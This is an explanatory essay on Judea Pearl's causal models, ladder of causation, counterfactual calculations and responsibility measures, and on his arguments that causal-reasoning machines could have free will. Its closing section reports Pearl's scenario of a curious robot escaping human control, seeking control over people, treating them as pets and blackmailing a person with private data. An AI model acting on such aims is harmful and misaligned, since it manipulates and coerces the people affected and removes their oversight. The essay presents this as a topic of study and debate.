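# Judea Pearl's view that machines able to reason about causes could gain free will and escape human control

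## Judea Pearl, causal models and the three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, is achievable and will have to reason about causes. He thinks such machines could have free will and moral responsibility, and could become a "new species" that people cannot control. He thinks today's language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not such machines.

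All of this depends on Pearl's account of what a human or machine needs to answer a question about cause and effect. He developed that account after his earlier success with probability, which he decided was not enough.

### From probability to causes

Pearl was born in Tel Aviv on September 4, 1936, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Judea Pearl*. He trained as an electrical engineer, worked on superconducting computer memories in industry, and joined UCLA in 1970. The practical AI programs of the following years were expert systems, which imitated a doctor or a mineral prospector by applying rules supplied by human experts. The rules were brittle, and programmers had no sound way to combine several uncertain ones.

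Probability theory gives rules for combining uncertainties, but the textbook method needs a table with a number for every combination of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. In an interview for The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl recalls asking how people manage without such tables. He answered that most facts are irrelevant to most questions, as the color of an uncle's eyes is to a diagnosis. A Bayesian network represents this in a diagram where each variable has its own small table and receives arrows only from the few variables it depends on directly. If none of the thirty facts depends directly on more than three others, 240 numbers are enough.

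Pearl spoke at the first conference on uncertainty in AI in 1985. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that people who shared Pearl's outlook were outside the field's mainstream at the time, and he credits Pearl with helping to lead the revolution that followed. Pearl published his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* in 1988.

Pearl had been sure that probability was enough to capture human reasoning. "I was wrong," he told The Peterman Post. It bothered him that experts who drew networks always drew the arrows from cause to effect, such as from disease to symptom, although arrows in either direction can carry the same probabilities. Causal networks were also easier to repair. When a new car model has its charger in a different place, a mechanic's causal network needs only one local change, which is not the case if the arrows are reversed.

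Neither algebra nor logic had a way to express the direction of causation. An equation linking air pressure to a barometer reading works equally well both ways, so a robot relying only on the equation might try to change the weather by moving the needle. In one of Pearl's favorite puzzles, a program is given two rules of logic: if the grass is wet, it rained, and if we break this bottle, the grass will get wet. The program concludes that if we break this bottle, it rained.

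Pearl's tools for reasoning under uncertainty were just beginning to work when he "left the arena", as he put it in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*. He spent the next decades on cause and effect. His technical treatise *Causality* came out in 2000, with a second edition in 2009. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, partly for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, according to Gianchandani's *ACM Names Judea Pearl 2011 Turing Award Winner* (2012). He and Dana Mackenzie wrote *The Book of Why* (2018) for general readers. Its second edition came out in 2025, according to *Judea Pearl*, his profile at UCLA's Samueli engineering school.

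### Causal models and the do-operator

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that state how other variables produce each one, so that changing one equation shows what an action would do. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the full definition, which has four parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
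- the variables that the model explains;
- one function for each explained variable, which computes its value from some of the others;
- a probability for every setting of the background variables.

All the uncertainty sits in the background. Once the background variables have their values, the functions fix everything else.

Pearl's standard example, which he has since put to ChatGPT as a test, is the firing squad from *Causality*. A court may order an execution. If it does, a captain signals, and two riflemen, A and B, shoot. In the probabilistic version the court gives the order with probability p, and rifleman A, who is nervous, may also shoot without a signal, with probability q. Either shot kills the prisoner. The background variables are the court's order (U) and A's nerves (W), and they are independent of each other. The model then needs four equations:

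- C = U. The captain signals exactly when the court gives the order.
- A = C or W. Rifleman A fires on the signal or from nerves.
- B = C. Rifleman B fires only on the signal.
- D = A or B. The prisoner dies if either man fires.

The equals sign here works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side determines the left. So "B = C" does not imply that forcing B to fire would make the captain signal.

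An intervention, written do(x), means setting a variable to a value from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing that it has that value. In the model, the chosen value replaces the equation for that variable, and every other equation stays the same. Pearl calls this surgery. For example, stopping rifleman A from firing means replacing "A = C or W" with "A = 0". The captain still signals on the court's order, and B still fires on the signal.

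This works only if the mechanisms are separate, so that someone can break one without disturbing the rest. A causal model is a claim about the world, so it can be false. For example, if tying A's hands would also make the captain lose his nerve, the equation for C is wrong and the surgery will give wrong answers.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's ladder of causation divides questions into three ranked levels, shown in a table in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

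The lowest level is association, or seeing. It covers what we can infer about Y from observing X, written as the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x). For example, a shop can calculate from its records alone how much more likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss.

The middle level is intervention, or doing. It concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets X to x. An example is the question of what would happen to sales if a shop doubled its price. Past sales do not answer this, even if the price has doubled before, because whatever caused the earlier increase may also have affected sales.

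Counterfactuals, or imagining, are at the top. These questions are about a particular case whose outcome is already known, such as what Joe would earn had he finished college, given that he left after two years and given what he earns now. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. His case for free will in machines starts from a question of this kind, "What if I had acted differently?"

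The ladder is now in common use. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (November 2026) still treats it as the standard framework and lists a machine-learning method for each of the two lower levels, with learning from data for association and trial-and-error choice among options for intervention. It lists no method for counterfactuals, and neither did the corresponding table by Bareinboim and colleagues six years earlier.

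The firing squad shows how far apart the levels can be. Let p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, and ask whether the prisoner is alive if A does not fire. In English that sounds like one question. There are only four possible situations:

| Court | Rifleman A | Probability | What happens | What happens if someone stops A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Nervous | 0.06 | Both fire, prisoner dies | B fires, prisoner dies |
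| Order | Calm | 0.54 | Both fire, prisoner dies | B fires, prisoner dies |
| No order | Nervous | 0.04 | A fires, prisoner dies | Nobody fires, prisoner lives |
| No order | Calm | 0.36 | Nobody fires, prisoner lives | Nobody fires, prisoner lives |

Suppose first that an onlooker sees that A did not fire. That happens only when there is no order and A is calm. Without an order, B does not fire either, so the prisoner is certainly alive (P(alive | A = 0) = 1). The fact that A did not fire is good evidence that the court gave no order, and therefore that B did not fire.

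Now suppose someone ties A's hands before the court decides. A's failure to shoot is no longer evidence about whether the court gave an order, because the rope would stop A from shooting either way. The probability of an order is unchanged, and the prisoner lives whenever there is no order. So P(alive | do(A = 0)) = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, which is 1 − p.

The last question is whether the prisoner, who is in fact dead, would be alive if A had not fired. His death rules out the situation in which nobody fired. The other three situations have a total probability of p + q − pq, or 0.64. Holding A back would have saved him in only one of them, where there was no order and A was nervous, and that situation has a probability of q(1 − p), or 0.04. The probability that he would be alive is therefore q(1 − p) / (p + q − pq), or 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.0625.

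The formula is Pearl's, slightly rearranged. *Computing LPMLN Using ASP and MLN Solvers* (2017) reports a check with p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, in which a general-purpose logic program gave the prisoner about an 8% chance of being alive if A had not fired. The formula gives the same result.

### How to compute a counterfactual

Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps, and the figure of 0.0625 comes out of them in order.

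1. Update on the facts. The prisoner is dead, so revise the probabilities of the background variables. The probability that the court gave the order rises from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.64, which is 0.9375.
2. Change the equation. Strike out "A = C or W" and write "A = 0", exactly as for an intervention.
3. Predict. Run the altered model with the revised probabilities. With A out of action the prisoner lives only if there was no order, and the probability of that is now 1 − 0.9375 = 0.0625.

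Without the updating, the result is 0.4, which is the answer to the question about tying A's hands in advance. The calculation has no answer if the equation isn't changed, because in this story a dead prisoner means that A fired. The result is about this prisoner, rather than prisoners generally, because the imagined case keeps the background of the real one, with the same court, decision and nerves.

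The change of equation is the disputed step. A sensible person might reply that if A had not fired, it would have been because the court gave no order, so B would not have fired either and the prisoner would be alive. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises this reading, using a version of the firing squad without nerves. It keeps the laws unchanged and traces the imagined difference back to the court's decision. In the version used here, this reading gives a probability of 1, instead of 0.0625, that the prisoner would be alive.

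Balke and Pearl had considered this kind of inference in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013), where the rifleman's name is Bob. They accept it for an unchanged, typical world. But they think a counterfactual calls for imagining an unexpected event, such as Bob deciding not to fire, much as a person does when weighing a decision. That seems right for decisions, though it is less convincing as an account of everything people mean by "would have". A rifleman wondering whether to hold his fire cannot undo the court's order by doing so, and a rifleman who later asks what difference he made should hold the order fixed for the same reason.

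Courts already use counterfactuals of Pearl's kind. Pearl notes that in a civil case, the defendant is at fault if the injury would more likely than not have been absent but for the defendant's action. By this test rifleman A is not at fault, because the probability that the prisoner would have lived if A had not fired is only 6.25%. Rifleman B is not at fault either, because A fired in every situation in which the prisoner died, which makes B's probability zero. The captain and the court are both at fault. If the court had given no order, or the captain no signal, the prisoner would have lived in the situation where the court actually gave the order and A was calm. The probability of that situation, given his death, is 0.54 / 0.64, or about 84%. Holding the riflemen responsible as well would require more than this test.

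### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl has long argued that answering a question at one level of the ladder requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues turned this into a theorem.

A hospital might have records of who was treated for a disease and who recovered, with all four combinations (treated or not, recovered or not) equally common. One possible mechanism is that treatment and recovery are separate coin tosses, so treating everybody would leave the recovery rate at one half. Bareinboim and colleagues construct another mechanism that produces the same records, but in which treating everybody would raise the rate to three quarters, because the patients the treatment would help are among those who do not get it. Nobody could tell the two mechanisms apart from records of this kind, however many there were.

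A randomized trial would close that gap, but trials leave a similar one a level up. Suppose half the patients in a trial survive with the treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have lived without it. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial's results are the same in both cases, and nobody can go back and withhold the treatment from her.

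The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this. For a given causal model, one level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that matches the given model on all the lower-level facts also matches it on all the higher-level ones. By the theorem, collapse almost never happens, in the technical sense that among all models over the same finite set of variables, those with any collapse have measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being one of them.

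*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves that there are no exceptions between association and intervention. There are some between intervention and counterfactuals, including fully deterministic systems. If a toy always squeaks when a child presses it and never otherwise, experiments are enough to establish what would have happened had the child left it alone. Pearl remarks that children usually learn the effects of actions in a deterministic playground, which is one of these exceptional cases.

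In the theorem, failure to collapse means only that lower-level information leaves at least one higher-level question unanswered. The same information may still answer others.

More important, the theorem covers only what can be inferred from information without added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that it doesn't show causal inference to be impossible in general, and one of their examples shows why. A drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors give it mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which occurs only in resistant people. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did.

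The records alone cannot reveal this. Suppose, though, that an analyst is willing to assume that doctors go by the symptom and that nothing else links their choice to survival. Then a standard formula applies:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The calculation averages the survival rates of treated patients with and without the symptom, weighting each rate by that group's share of the whole population. About 24% of people have the symptom, and all of them survive on the drug. Fewer than 2% of treated patients without it survive. The weighted average is 25%, which is the true effect of treating everyone. The calculation requires only observational records and one assumption about doctors.

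*Position* (2025), a paper on probabilistic modeling, argues that ordinary probability is sufficient for causal inference, including interventions and counterfactuals, provided one writes down "the probability of everything". This challenges the need for a special calculus to express causal assumptions. It does not contradict the theorem, because "everything" has to include what would happen under an intervention, and the records alone do not supply that.

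The theorem also does not rule out any kind of machine. Its premises concern only models and the facts that hold in them, so the limit applies equally to a neural network, a logic program or a human statistician with nothing except observational data such as hospital records. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of computing time, memory or data makes up for being confined to one level. But a machine that runs experiments has information about interventions, whatever its design, and a machine whose builders give it a causal diagram has assumptions to work with. In 2018 Pearl placed deep learning at the level of association on the condition that the system optimizes some property of the observed data "while making no reference to the world outside the data". No theorem can settle whether a particular machine meets that condition, because that depends on what it has learned from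 and what its builders put in.

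## Pearl's case that machines can have free will and moral responsibility

A machine that can work out what would have happened had events gone differently can, in principle, apply the same reasoning to its own behavior. Pearl thinks free will comes from this ability. In *Judea Pearl on the future of causality and computer intelligence* (Cambridge University Press, 2012), he predicted lively discussion of free will as robots became better at counterfactual and introspective reasoning, which they need to learn from regret. By regret he means comparing what happened with what would have happened had one acted differently, and changing later behavior accordingly.

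### The argument in six steps

Pearl has made the argument piecemeal, in interviews over several years. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Strong AI is feasible. Pearl told Martin Ford, in Packt's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that he had not "seen any theoretical impediment to strong AI".
2. Strong AI needs causal reasoning. Pearl told Ford he had no doubt that it was essential, but added, "Whether it is sufficient, I'm not sure." It does not solve the problems of recognizing objects or understanding language.
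3. Machines can compute counterfactuals. "We know today what it takes to interpret counterfactuals," he said to Ford. The method is the three-step one used for the firing squad.
4. A machine can apply the method to itself. For this it needs "a rough blueprint" of its own software, including its abilities, beliefs, goals and desires. It can then ask, "What if I had done things differently?"
5. A sense of having had a choice helps the machine learn. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that evolution had evidently found the sensation of free will "computationally desirable".
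6. A machine that works this way has free will. It would act as though it had free will and treat other machines as though they had it, and nobody could tell the difference. "Faking it is having it," Pearl told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019.

Pearl gives less support for the feasibility of human-level AI than his confidence suggests. On Mindscape's *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, he said he was "absolutely sure" that AI would reach human levels of intelligence, then asked how anyone could be sure of a conjecture, and answered that he saw no impediment. He refused to say when it would happen. Pearl has spent decades looking, so his failure to see an obstacle is some evidence that none exists, but it doesn't prove it.

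Little of the case for free will depends on it, though. Pearl's favorite example is a team of soccer-playing robots, which don't need general abilities at the human level. If the later steps are right, a fairly limited machine could have free will in Pearl's sense. That makes the conclusion easier to reach, perhaps too easy, as the casino example below suggests.

### Why soccer robots would blame each other

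Suppose a coach tells a player, "You should have passed the ball." The coach doesn't know which part of the player's brain to adjust, but the player has a rough idea, adjusts it, and passes next time. Pearl told Fridman that the coach would otherwise have to tell the player to change the software, which is hopeless if the coach doesn't know the software. The coach couldn't give the player a rule either, because the right moment to pass is hard to define and the player has to judge it under pressure.

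Pearl expects robots to benefit in the same way. He told Quanta Magazine that the first sign of free will would be robots reproaching each other in this language ("I was waiting for you and you didn't!"), and the next would be better soccer. When one robot tells another "you should have" passed the ball, it implies that the other could have controlled whatever urges made it keep the ball.

Better soccer is a much more important sign than the reproach, because a builder could make any robot play a recording of the reproach. Pearl said in 2019 that a test of free will did not exist yet, but his example suggests one. Two teams of identical robots would receive the same information about lost balls and missed goals, but only one team could exchange messages about what a teammate should have done. If the team exchanging messages didn't improve faster, the sense of choice wouldn't be helping the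 robots in the way Pearl thinks it does.

His appeal to evolution is weaker. He infers that the sensation of free will must be useful because people have it. In a spring 2024 interview for the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, he said that otherwise people would not have stayed hooked on the illusion for centuries. But evolution also produces by-products that help nobody. In the same interview he made a better proposal, which was to put intelligent machines through many environments, where he expects those with the illusion to overcome the rest. Researchers could then find out what computational advantage the illusion gave them and program that advantage directly. The machines without the illusion might win, in which case he would be wrong.

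### What the machine knows about itself

Pearl's account relies heavily on the blueprint, which he told Ford has to be rough because a total mapping of the machine's software would violate Turing's halting problem. That reason is not quite right, because a program can contain a complete copy of its own code. Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. So a machine may hold all of its code and still have no sure way of foreseeing what it will do without running it. A rough blueprint is still the sensible thing to build, just as a driver needs to know what the brake does but not the position of every molecule in it.

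Pearl explains several other mental capacities through a machine's blueprint of its own software. When Ford asked whether a machine could be conscious and have inner experience, Pearl said that every machine already has an inner experience, then described the blueprint. He told Fridman, "For me, consciousness is having a blueprint of your software." In his account, a machine gets this blueprint by looking at itself as part of its environment. It can then consider changing a piece of the blueprint and see that it would perform differently, which Pearl says is what we mean by free will. Following the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, he described emotions to Ford as a chemical system for setting priorities, which sometimes overrides reasoning when something urgent comes up.

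Pearl explains compassion as a machine using its blueprint, or model of itself, to understand others. The machine saves effort by treating another machine or a person as a variation on that model, and can then imagine that the other suffers pain as it would. On the Mindscape podcast, Pearl imagined one such robot telling another that it understood the other's behavior and would have done the same in that situation, then asking whether the other had noticed something the first had missed.

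Pearl's argument has two gaps. It moves from "you're like me" to "I will not hate you" in one step, but a machine that understands what hurts someone also needs a reason to care, since a torturer can use the same understanding. A robot that models a person on itself will also make mistakes wherever people and robots differ, for instance about how bad it is to be switched off for an hour.

Pearl also explains evil in terms of software components. In his account, a person has something like a module that permits them to satisfy greed or a grievance, and other modules, including compassion, that maintain the norms of society. He told Quanta Magazine that evil is the belief that "your greed or grievance supersedes all standard norms of society". He expects people to know that a robot is capable of evil when it consistently ignores the components that maintain those norms, whether programmers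 put them there or people expected the robot to have learned them.

By that sign alone, a robot with a broken compassion module would count as evil, since it ignores the module every time. The definition for people includes a motive, but the sign for robots does not. Pearl's own tools could add one by testing whether the robot would have heeded the module if it had nothing to gain by ignoring it. If so, its greed is the cause; otherwise, the robot needs a repair.

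### A gambler who treats an urge as evidence

In one example, a decision-maker does measurably better by considering its own inclination before acting on it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a greedy casino with two slot machines. The casino has found that drunkenness and blinking lights on the machines together predict which machine a gambler will choose. The gamblers don't know this. The machines can sense drunkenness, and the casino has set the odds to exploit the gamblers' habits. The four combinations of drunkenness and blinking lights in the table are equally likely.

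| Gambler | Lights | Urge | Chance of winning if the gambler follows the urge | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their urges win 15% of the time, the average of the fourth column. Those who choose by tossing a coin win 30% of the time, and those who always do the opposite of their urges win 45% of the time.

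The law requires a payout of at least 30%. Inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor, assign each to a machine at random, and find that the machines pay out exactly 30%, but the casino's ordinary customers are getting only 15%.

A gambler gains nothing by asking which machine is better, because both pay 15% among ordinary customers and both pay 30% in the inspectors' trial. The gambler should instead ask a counterfactual question about their own situation: "I am about to play machine 1. What would my chances be if I played machine 2?"

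The two sets of figures are enough to answer it, even for someone who has never seen the casino's table. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 would have chosen it anyway, and people like that win 15% of the time. The other half were inclined towards machine 1. Call their chance of winning on machine 2 *q*. The average for everyone sent to machine 2 is 30%, so

0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × *q*

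and *q* is 0.45. Records of what people choose and an experiment that overrides their choices have together answered a question that neither could answer alone.

The general rule is to note the action *x* one is inclined to take and then choose the action *a* with the highest value of E(Y_a | x), the average result of doing *a* among those inclined to do *x*. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call this the regret decision criterion. A gambler who follows it asks "Should I have done otherwise?" just before betting instead of after losing.

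They tested it in simulations of 1,000 plays, each repeated 1,000 times, and measured how far each algorithm's results fell below the best possible. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the urge fell short by about 150 wins, or 0.15 per play, the same as tossing a coin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such an algorithm's losses keep growing in proportion to the number of plays, so more experience doesn't help. The causal algorithm fell short by about 1 win.

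In a second scenario, the usual evidence is misleading. Machine 1 looks better in the customers' records (40% against 15%), but machine 2 looks slightly better in a randomized trial (37.5% against 35%). The best policy is again to go against the urge, whichever machine the urge is for. The standard algorithm fell short by about 84 wins and the causal one by about 5.

A third algorithm in the simulations complicates the lesson. It was the standard algorithm with the urge added to its data, and it won only 11 fewer times than the causal algorithm in the first scenario and 13 fewer in the second. So in the first scenario, about 93% of the improvement came from including the urge in the data. The causal algorithm's remaining advantage came from using the customers' records from the beginning, which let it favour the machine that seemed better early on.

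Pearl can fairly reply that an algorithm that keeps separate results for each urge is estimating a counterfactual by experiment, whatever its programmer calls it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe nearly the same procedure, in which an agent is interrupted just before acting, treats the interrupted choice as an intention, deliberates, and only then acts. They also warn that some variables are not safe to use this way, and that identifying the safe ones requires causal knowledge.

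The casino example supports the claim that an agent can do better by observing its own inclinations and considering acting against them. It doesn't show that the agent gains anything from a feeling of freedom. The causal algorithm is twelve lines long, receives the urge as an input, and has no blueprint of itself beyond that one variable. Yet it computes what would happen if it acted otherwise and does better as a result, so it would have free will if that were all free will required.

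### Measuring responsibility

Responsibility also involves something that can be computed. Under the civil-law test, neither rifleman in the firing squad is at fault. Many people will feel that this result is wrong, since both men shot the prisoner.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a definition of causation that Joseph Halpern developed with Pearl, and turn it into a measure. The degree of responsibility of an action for an outcome is

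1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things one would have to change to reach a situation in which the outcome depended on the action. An action that is not a cause at all gets zero. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote already decides the result, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

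When both riflemen fire on the captain's signal, the prisoner's death does not depend on A's shot, because B's would have killed him. Holding B back is the one change needed to make the death depend on A's shot, so *k* is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2, as is B's. If neither man would have fired without the signal, the captain's responsibility is 1. The three values add up to 2, so they do not divide a fixed total, and finding the riflemen partly responsible does not reduce the captain's responsibility.

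Responsibility in this sense depends on what actually happened. Chockler and Halpern define blame differently, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what the agent believed before acting. Suppose the probability of an order to fire is 0.6, and rifleman A is jumpy and fires before learning whether there is one. If there is an order, B fires too and A's responsibility is 1/2. Otherwise, A alone kills the prisoner and his responsibility is 1. His degree of blame is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.7.

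A person's degree of responsibility can differ greatly from their degree of blame. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the man who holds it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who gives a drug without knowing of its fatal side effect may have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0. A lawyer would then argue that the doctor should have known, and blame would have to be recalculated from the beliefs the doctor should have had.

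The measure also matches human judgment fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a triangle-counting game to study how people assign responsibility within groups. The measure predicted people's answers better than a simple counterfactual test or a rule based on how far off each player's count was. A robot that used the measure would probably assign blame in a way its human teammates recognized, which is the kind of communication Pearl wants.

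### Does a useful sense of choice amount to free will?

Pearl said on Mindscape that he doesn't feel he can learn much from philosophers, who never had a machine to try out their ideas about thinking. In 2024 he predicted that AI would solve the problem of free will to the satisfaction of all philosophers. That would be difficult, because they disagree about what the problem is. Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if the past and the laws of nature settled it in advance, while incompatibilists think this is impossible.

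The disagreement is about what "could have acted otherwise" means, and Pearl's mathematics uses a meaning compatible with determinism. In a causal model, the background conditions fix what the machine does. To work out what would have happened had it acted otherwise, one replaces the equation for its action. This can give a definite answer even though the unaltered machine was only going to do one thing. A compatibilist may be satisfied with that, but an incompatibilist will object that the machine acts differently only after someone has changed its equation.

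Compatibilism considerably strengthens Pearl's case. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for free will. The system must be an agent that acts on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to which one it takes. A competent adult signing a contract meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. List argues that no judge asks whether a defendant could break the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character, so nobody should ask this of a machine. Being made of mechanical parts doesn't matter either. List quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that people are made of some hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

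But List's conditions differ from Pearl's in that none of them mentions a blueprint of oneself, regret or consciousness. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes a study by the philosopher Frank Martela, who applied conditions of this kind to Voyager, an agent built on a language model that plays the video game Minecraft, and to an imaginary killer drone. Martela concluded that both seem to meet all three. List makes no such claim about current systems, and language models are not the machines Pearl has in mind. If Martela is right, a machine can have free will without most of what Pearl wants to build into it. The self-model may then matter less for the ability to choose than for the ability to change how one chooses, which bears more directly on responsibility.

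Some compatibilists would consider Pearl's counterfactual irrelevant to freedom. Dennett has argued that a free choice needs no alternatives. His example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thinks Luther's choice was free because it was fully his own. List replies that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Pearl's argument depends on List being right, or on alternatives mattering for some other reason, such as learning.

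Incompatibilists come in two kinds, which raise different problems for Pearl. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here) believe that people have free will and that it requires an open future, one that isn't already determined. They deny that faking free will amounts to having it, because two machines could behave identically while only one had an open future. An engineer could supply some openness by wiring in a source of quantum randomness, but a robot that passes the ball because an atom decayed has no more control than one that follows a program. Libertarians therefore have to explain what else free will requires, and why brains have it and machines couldn't.

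Skeptics say that nobody has free will. As List summarizes their view, people have no more control over what they take for free choices than over their reflexes. A skeptic can agree with nearly everything Pearl says about useful illusions and still deny that free will exists, because a useful belief can be false. Blum and Blum take roughly this position in a 2022 paper that List cites. They say that a deterministic entity in a deterministic world can't have free will as people usually understand it, but can rightly and firmly believe that it does.

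Pearl himself sometimes sounds like a skeptic. In 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that we would "absolutely" have robots with free will, but in 2019 he called free will "an illusion that we AI people are gonna solve". In the 2024 interview with the Causal Bandits Podcast, he said that machines would act as though they had free will. A statement that they don't have it follows in the transcript, which is rough at that point and may run the two speakers together.

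Pearl's best reply, which also makes the most sense of all three statements, is that machines can have whatever people have. He told Fridman that the firing of neurons is deterministic to a first approximation, so he already thinks a mechanism produces human choices. If people's sense that they could have acted otherwise is enough for free will, then a machine with the same sense, serving the same function, has free will too. If that sense isn't enough, people don't have free will either. A skeptic about free will can accept that conclusion, but a libertarian has to identify what else in people gives them free will.

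By replying this way, Pearl gives up the slogan "Faking it is having it." The slogan is true of abilities, since a machine that seems to play excellent chess, game after game, does play excellent chess. But it isn't true of everything, since someone who seems to be in pain may not be. The dispute between compatibilists and libertarians is over whether free will is an ability, so the slogan can't settle it.

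The twelve-line algorithm is still a problem. Pearl could reply that a minute of conversation would expose it, because it can consider acting otherwise in only one kind of situation and can't discuss the matter with anyone. That seems right, but it makes free will a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which a machine has enough.

### Does computing blame make a machine blameworthy?

Calculating the riflemen's shares of responsibility doesn't make someone a party to the shooting. Having a share isn't enough for moral responsibility either. Chockler and Halpern also apply their measure to the states of a computer program being checked for errors, where a state may have a responsibility of 1/3 for the program's meeting its specification, though nobody would blame the state morally.

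They say they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, though both seem necessary for moral questions. In their example, President Truman was unquestionably partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether the bombing was morally reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

Pearl's machine is meant to have some of these missing parts. Its blueprint includes its goals, so it has something like intentions. It can work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. It has components that carry social norms, and it can change itself after doing badly. A machine with all of that would be a much better candidate for blame than a program that only does the arithmetic, because it could recognize a reproach and act on it.

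This is a good case for blaming machines in order to improve them, but it gives less support to the idea that a machine could deserve blame. The coach's complaint can improve a player whether or not the player deserved it, so a skeptic about free will could coach the same way. Pearl's argument also assumes that the coach can't access the player's software. Engineers often can access a robot's, and fixing the fault may then be quicker than discussing it. Blame becomes useful again when a machine has learned its behavior and its engineers can't find the part that caused a mistake.

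Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whom List cites, argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. If so, people could hold machines to moral standards before philosophers agree on whether machines have free will. But the argument would not show that punishing a machine is ever fair, and Pearl's robots punish a player that fails to pass by benching it for the next two games.

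Benching a player is a punishment only if the player minds. Pearl can say that a robot minds if playing is one of the goals in its blueprint and missing a match upsets its priorities, since that is roughly what he thinks emotions are. People who believe that punishment has to feel like something will answer that he has left out the part of consciousness that matters. Pearl has heard this objection before, but he told Fridman that "I lose them" when people start to explain what they really mean by consciousness.

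## Pearl's case that such machines could escape human control

A robot that can change how it chooses may choose things its makers never wanted. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, Pearl said he could see how a machine might acquire free will, consciousness and a "desire to play around with people". His main argument for the danger starts with a baby playing in its crib.

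### The baby in the crib

Pearl thinks people learn about causes through "playful manipulation", as he called it in his interview with Ford for Packt. For example, a baby bangs its toys about until it discovers that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones don't. Scientists do much the same with more advanced equipment. Pearl argues that a machine with general intelligence would also have to explore this way, because its environment may change.

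The causal hierarchy theorem partly supports him, since a baby that only watched would learn nothing but associations. But a learner doesn't have to do all the experimenting itself. Pearl said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a machine watching executions could learn something about who obeys whom if a rifleman happened to be sick one day. The chance illness would serve as an experiment. A machine could also start with a causal model written by people, which Pearl told Quanta Magazine he expected to be the first step. So a machine can get some causal knowledge without exploring, though it may need to explore to keep that knowledge up to date.

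Pearl's next premise is about motive. He told The Peterman Post that babies are born with a curiosity that is really a wish to control their surroundings, and that they are restless until they have control or the illusion of it. For example, once a baby knows which toys make a noise, it can go back to its pacifier. He thinks adults need control so strongly that they hold on to hopeless beliefs, such as that sacrificing a child will end a drought.

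His interviewer then suggested building a baby robot that would play with toys at random and pass what it learned to a language model. "That is indeed the danger," Pearl said. A robot with a baby's restlessness would find people doing things it didn't control, and would want to change that. It might turn them into pets, or use them for its own needs. In Pearl's example of blackmail, the robot uses the large amount of data it has about you to work out which of your thoughts you would hate your wife to hear, then threatens to tell her.

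In Pearl's scenario, the builders give the robot a desire for control because they want it to have a child's curiosity and to cope when its environment changes. But nobody tells it to control people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a more familiar worry from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that a machine may derive harmful subgoals from a goal people give it. Pearl instead traces the danger to the same curiosity that makes the machine intelligent.

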